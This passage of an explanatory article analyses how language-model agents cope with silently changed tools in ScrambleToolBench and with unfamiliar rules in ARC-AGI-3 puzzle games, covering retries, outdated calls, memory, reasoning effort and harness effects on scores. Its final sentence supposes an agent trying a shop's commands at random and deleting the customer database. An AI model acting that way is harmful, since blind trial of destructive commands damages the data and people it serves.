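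|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 40 | 50 | 46 |
| 2 | 16 | 30 | 26 | 33 |
| 3 | 8 | 34 | 20 | 38 |
| 4 | 9 | 27 | 13 | 33 |
| 5 | 6 | 24 | 7 | 43 |

Without drift, both models came close to the minimum of five actions by the last task. With drift, Gemini still needed 24 actions and Sonnet 43, while an agent that traced every change would have needed about nine.

Toh and colleagues attribute every action beyond the minimum of five to recovery. By that measure, Gemini used 5.6 times the reference of 4.25 extra actions, and Sonnet used 7.5 times. But the agents also used more than five actions when the rules hadn't changed, because they were still learning what the tools did. Subtracting those extra actions leaves about 19 per task for Gemini and 21 for Sonnet, which is between four and five times the reference.

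Neither model had identified all the tools before the first change, so neither could have relied on a complete trace. Identifying them all takes 47 calls, one for each of the nine tools without arguments and two for each of the other 19. By the end of the first task, Gemini had successfully used an average of 21 of the 28 tools, and Sonnet 22. If the changes were unrelated to which tools the agent knew, it would have known all seven moved tools only about 10% to 14% of the time.

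A single step of the trace requires much less knowledge than the whole trace, but the models rarely took one. After seeing that a name had changed, Gemini called the next name in the chain within three actions in 11.0% of cases, compared with 10.8% for choosing at random among the known names. Sonnet did so in 14.1% of cases, compared with 10.6% for random choice, a difference too large to be chance.

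### Retries, outdated names and giving up

A timeout in ScrambleToolBench is much easier to diagnose than the shop's ambiguous error. The message identifies it as a timeout, while calling a tool whose name has been reassigned returns another tool's output or a request for different arguments. The timeout results are therefore weak evidence of how well agents handle an ambiguous failure.

Even with this clear signal, models differed greatly in how often they immediately repeated a call that had timed out, from 72% of these calls for Claude Sonnet 5 to none for GPT-OSS 20B. Toh and colleagues interpret a high rate as a sign that the model attributes the failure to noise. But a higher rate did not always go with more completed episodes. Gemini 3.5 Flash immediately repeated only 13% and completed 85% of the episodes, while GPT-5.4 repeated 47% and completed 5%. An agent that is still exploring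 may not need the result of the call that failed.

Toh and colleagues also report that most models repeated a smaller share of timed-out calls when all the complications were present. This holds for eight of the 15 models if we count later retries. The rate stayed about the same or rose for the three strongest models, and Sonnet 5 eventually repeated 89% of these calls, up from 79%.

With drift, the models kept calling outdated tool names. Qwen 3.6 27B did so 3.7 times per task, Gemini 3.1 Pro 2.8 times, Claude Sonnet 5 2.3 times and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.9 times. Some of these calls are unavoidable, since an agent discovers a change by calling a name that no longer does what it expects, but repeated calls are a sign of belief inertia. In one episode, Qwen had used fn_fc40 to search for files. After a change, the same name returned empty results, so Qwen tried different search patterns. It assumed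 that it had the wrong file name and didn't consider that it might be calling the wrong tool.

Weak models often made few outdated calls because they gave up early. In the versions with hidden names, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro quit in every episode they failed. Gemini 3.5 Flash never quit, and Claude Sonnet 5 almost never did. Part of the difference in success between models therefore comes from persistence rather than from how well they revise their beliefs.

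### What memory and more reasoning changed

Four of the models were also tested with a structured memory. One store held procedures that had solved a task, and another recorded what each name seemed to do, along with its expected arguments and a confidence level. The agent could update either store whenever it acted.

Memory raised the average completion rate by 14 percentage points with drift and by 9 with everything combined. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most in the combined version, completing ten of 20 episodes instead of four. With drift, memory also reduced Gemini's exact repeat calls from 38 to 25 per episode. But outdated memory entries can be harmful, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made slightly more calls to outdated names when it had memory.

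Memory didn't lead Gemini to trace the changes. Gemini took the next step in the chain in 12.8% of cases, compared with 10.9% for random choice, a difference that could be due to chance. In one episode, Gemini deleted its old list after noting that the names might have changed again. Toh and colleagues describe this as careful memory management because it prevents the agent from relying on outdated entries. But cycle tracing needs those entries because they show where each tool used to be. Marking the list as outdated would have prevented the same mistakes and kept the information.

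More reasoning had a larger effect on success. With drift, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 10% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 60% to 100%. At low effort, all of Gemini's failures came from quitting, and all of Sonnet's came from running out of actions.

More reasoning made Sonnet's search less wasteful, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that more reasoning only amplifies brute-force search. At high effort, Sonnet made 132 calls per episode to names it had already explored, compared with 164 at low effort. It also used fewer tokens per solved task (11,652 against 13,274), while Gemini's token use hardly changed. More reasoning did not make Sonnet more likely to follow the chain, which it did in 14% of cases at both levels.

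### Correcting false beliefs in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests a related ability with puzzle games that have no instructions. The player sees a coloured grid and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud while they played, and kept 144 runs in which the player completed the game. They compared these with 119 successful runs by language models, using published records from three harnesses, VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

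In one game, a player concluded that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change. The player later discovered that clicking the end of the shape was enough and took back the explanation. Liu and colleagues counted how often players corrected false conclusions like this one, as well as failed plans and slips such as clicking in the wrong place.

| Type of error | Corrected by people | Corrected by models |
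|---|---|---|
| False conclusion about a rule | 11 of 15 (73%) | 451 of 593 (76%) |
| Plan that failed to reach its goal | 916 of 1,002 (91%) | 728 of 822 (89%) |
| Action that differed from the intended one | 134 of 136 (99%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |

The rates for false conclusions are similar, but with only 15 human cases, the true human rate could be from about 50% to 90%. All the runs in the comparison succeeded, which probably makes both groups look better at correcting themselves than they usually are. The models' larger number of false conclusions doesn't show that they were wrong more often, because they write their beliefs down in notes and code, while people leave many of theirs unspoken.

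Both groups recovered from failed plans more often than they corrected false conclusions about rules. The models completed their games without visibly correcting 142 false conclusions. An agent can evidently succeed with a wrong rule if it finds another route or doesn't need the rule again.

Models also sometimes gave up correct rules. GPT-6 Astra abandoned 55 of the 221 main rules it had recognised under the benchmark's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It abandoned 4 of 132 under a harness that preserved its reasoning between steps. The comparison is uncertain because the published records from the second harness show less of what the model believed, so some lapses may not appear in them.

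### Where current models stand

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends partly on how many actions a player uses compared with people, so a model can't reach 100% by trying everything. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. When it could also run code, it wrote a simulator for each game, and in one game it wrote a separate program to check its predictions against what happened.

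Much of this performance depends on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 to keeping the model's reasoning between steps and compressing long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives scores for newer models with the standard harness and with a "provider adapter" that uses similar settings:

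| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

A smaller open model can also do well if its harness keeps good records. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that tests each hypothesis with a short batch of actions. It saves confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in separate records that remain available when the context fills up. The agent scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard, although Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than any single one.

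These scores show that current models can learn unfamiliar rules efficiently, but not how well they would do in ScrambleToolBench. The ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, and their later levels add rules or combine familiar ones rather than making a correct rule false. The newest models that Toh and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are also older than those at the top of the ARC-AGI-3 list.

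Skill at these games may not transfer fully to other unfamiliar rules either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It also scored below the older model on a Witness game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that these results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning.

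### Whether search counts as revision

Claude Sonnet 5 completed every ScrambleToolBench episode with drift, mostly by searching. This could reasonably be called reliable revision, since the agent always noticed that its tools had changed and found the ones it needed. Search also works for more kinds of change than cycle tracing, which requires every old tool to still be available under another name. If a real update deleted a tool or changed what it did, the trace would lead to a tool the agent had never seen, and the agent would have to search anyway.

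One objection is that the result depends on a generous limit and a small number of tools. If there were 280 names and seven of them moved, tracing would still take at most six extra calls, but finding one tool by random search would take about 140. An agent that stops searching once it finds the tool it needs may also leave other outdated entries in its notes, which would help explain why Sonnet needed more actions in the fifth task than in the second.

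An agent can revise its world model by searching if it keeps what it finds, as EvoBelief did after the silent change of keys in MiniGrid. The ScrambleToolBench agents also learned from their searches, since their action counts fell over time when there was no drift. But when there was drift, they made little use of what they already knew to narrow the next search. Sonnet's perfect score is therefore good evidence that it can recover when it has up to 100 actions per task, but weak evidence that it can revise its world model when it has only a few.

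Searching was also safe in ScrambleToolBench, because the 28 tools only look things up or convert text, and a wrong guess wasted one action. An agent that tried the shop's commands one after another could delete the customer database before it found the command that deploys the new version.
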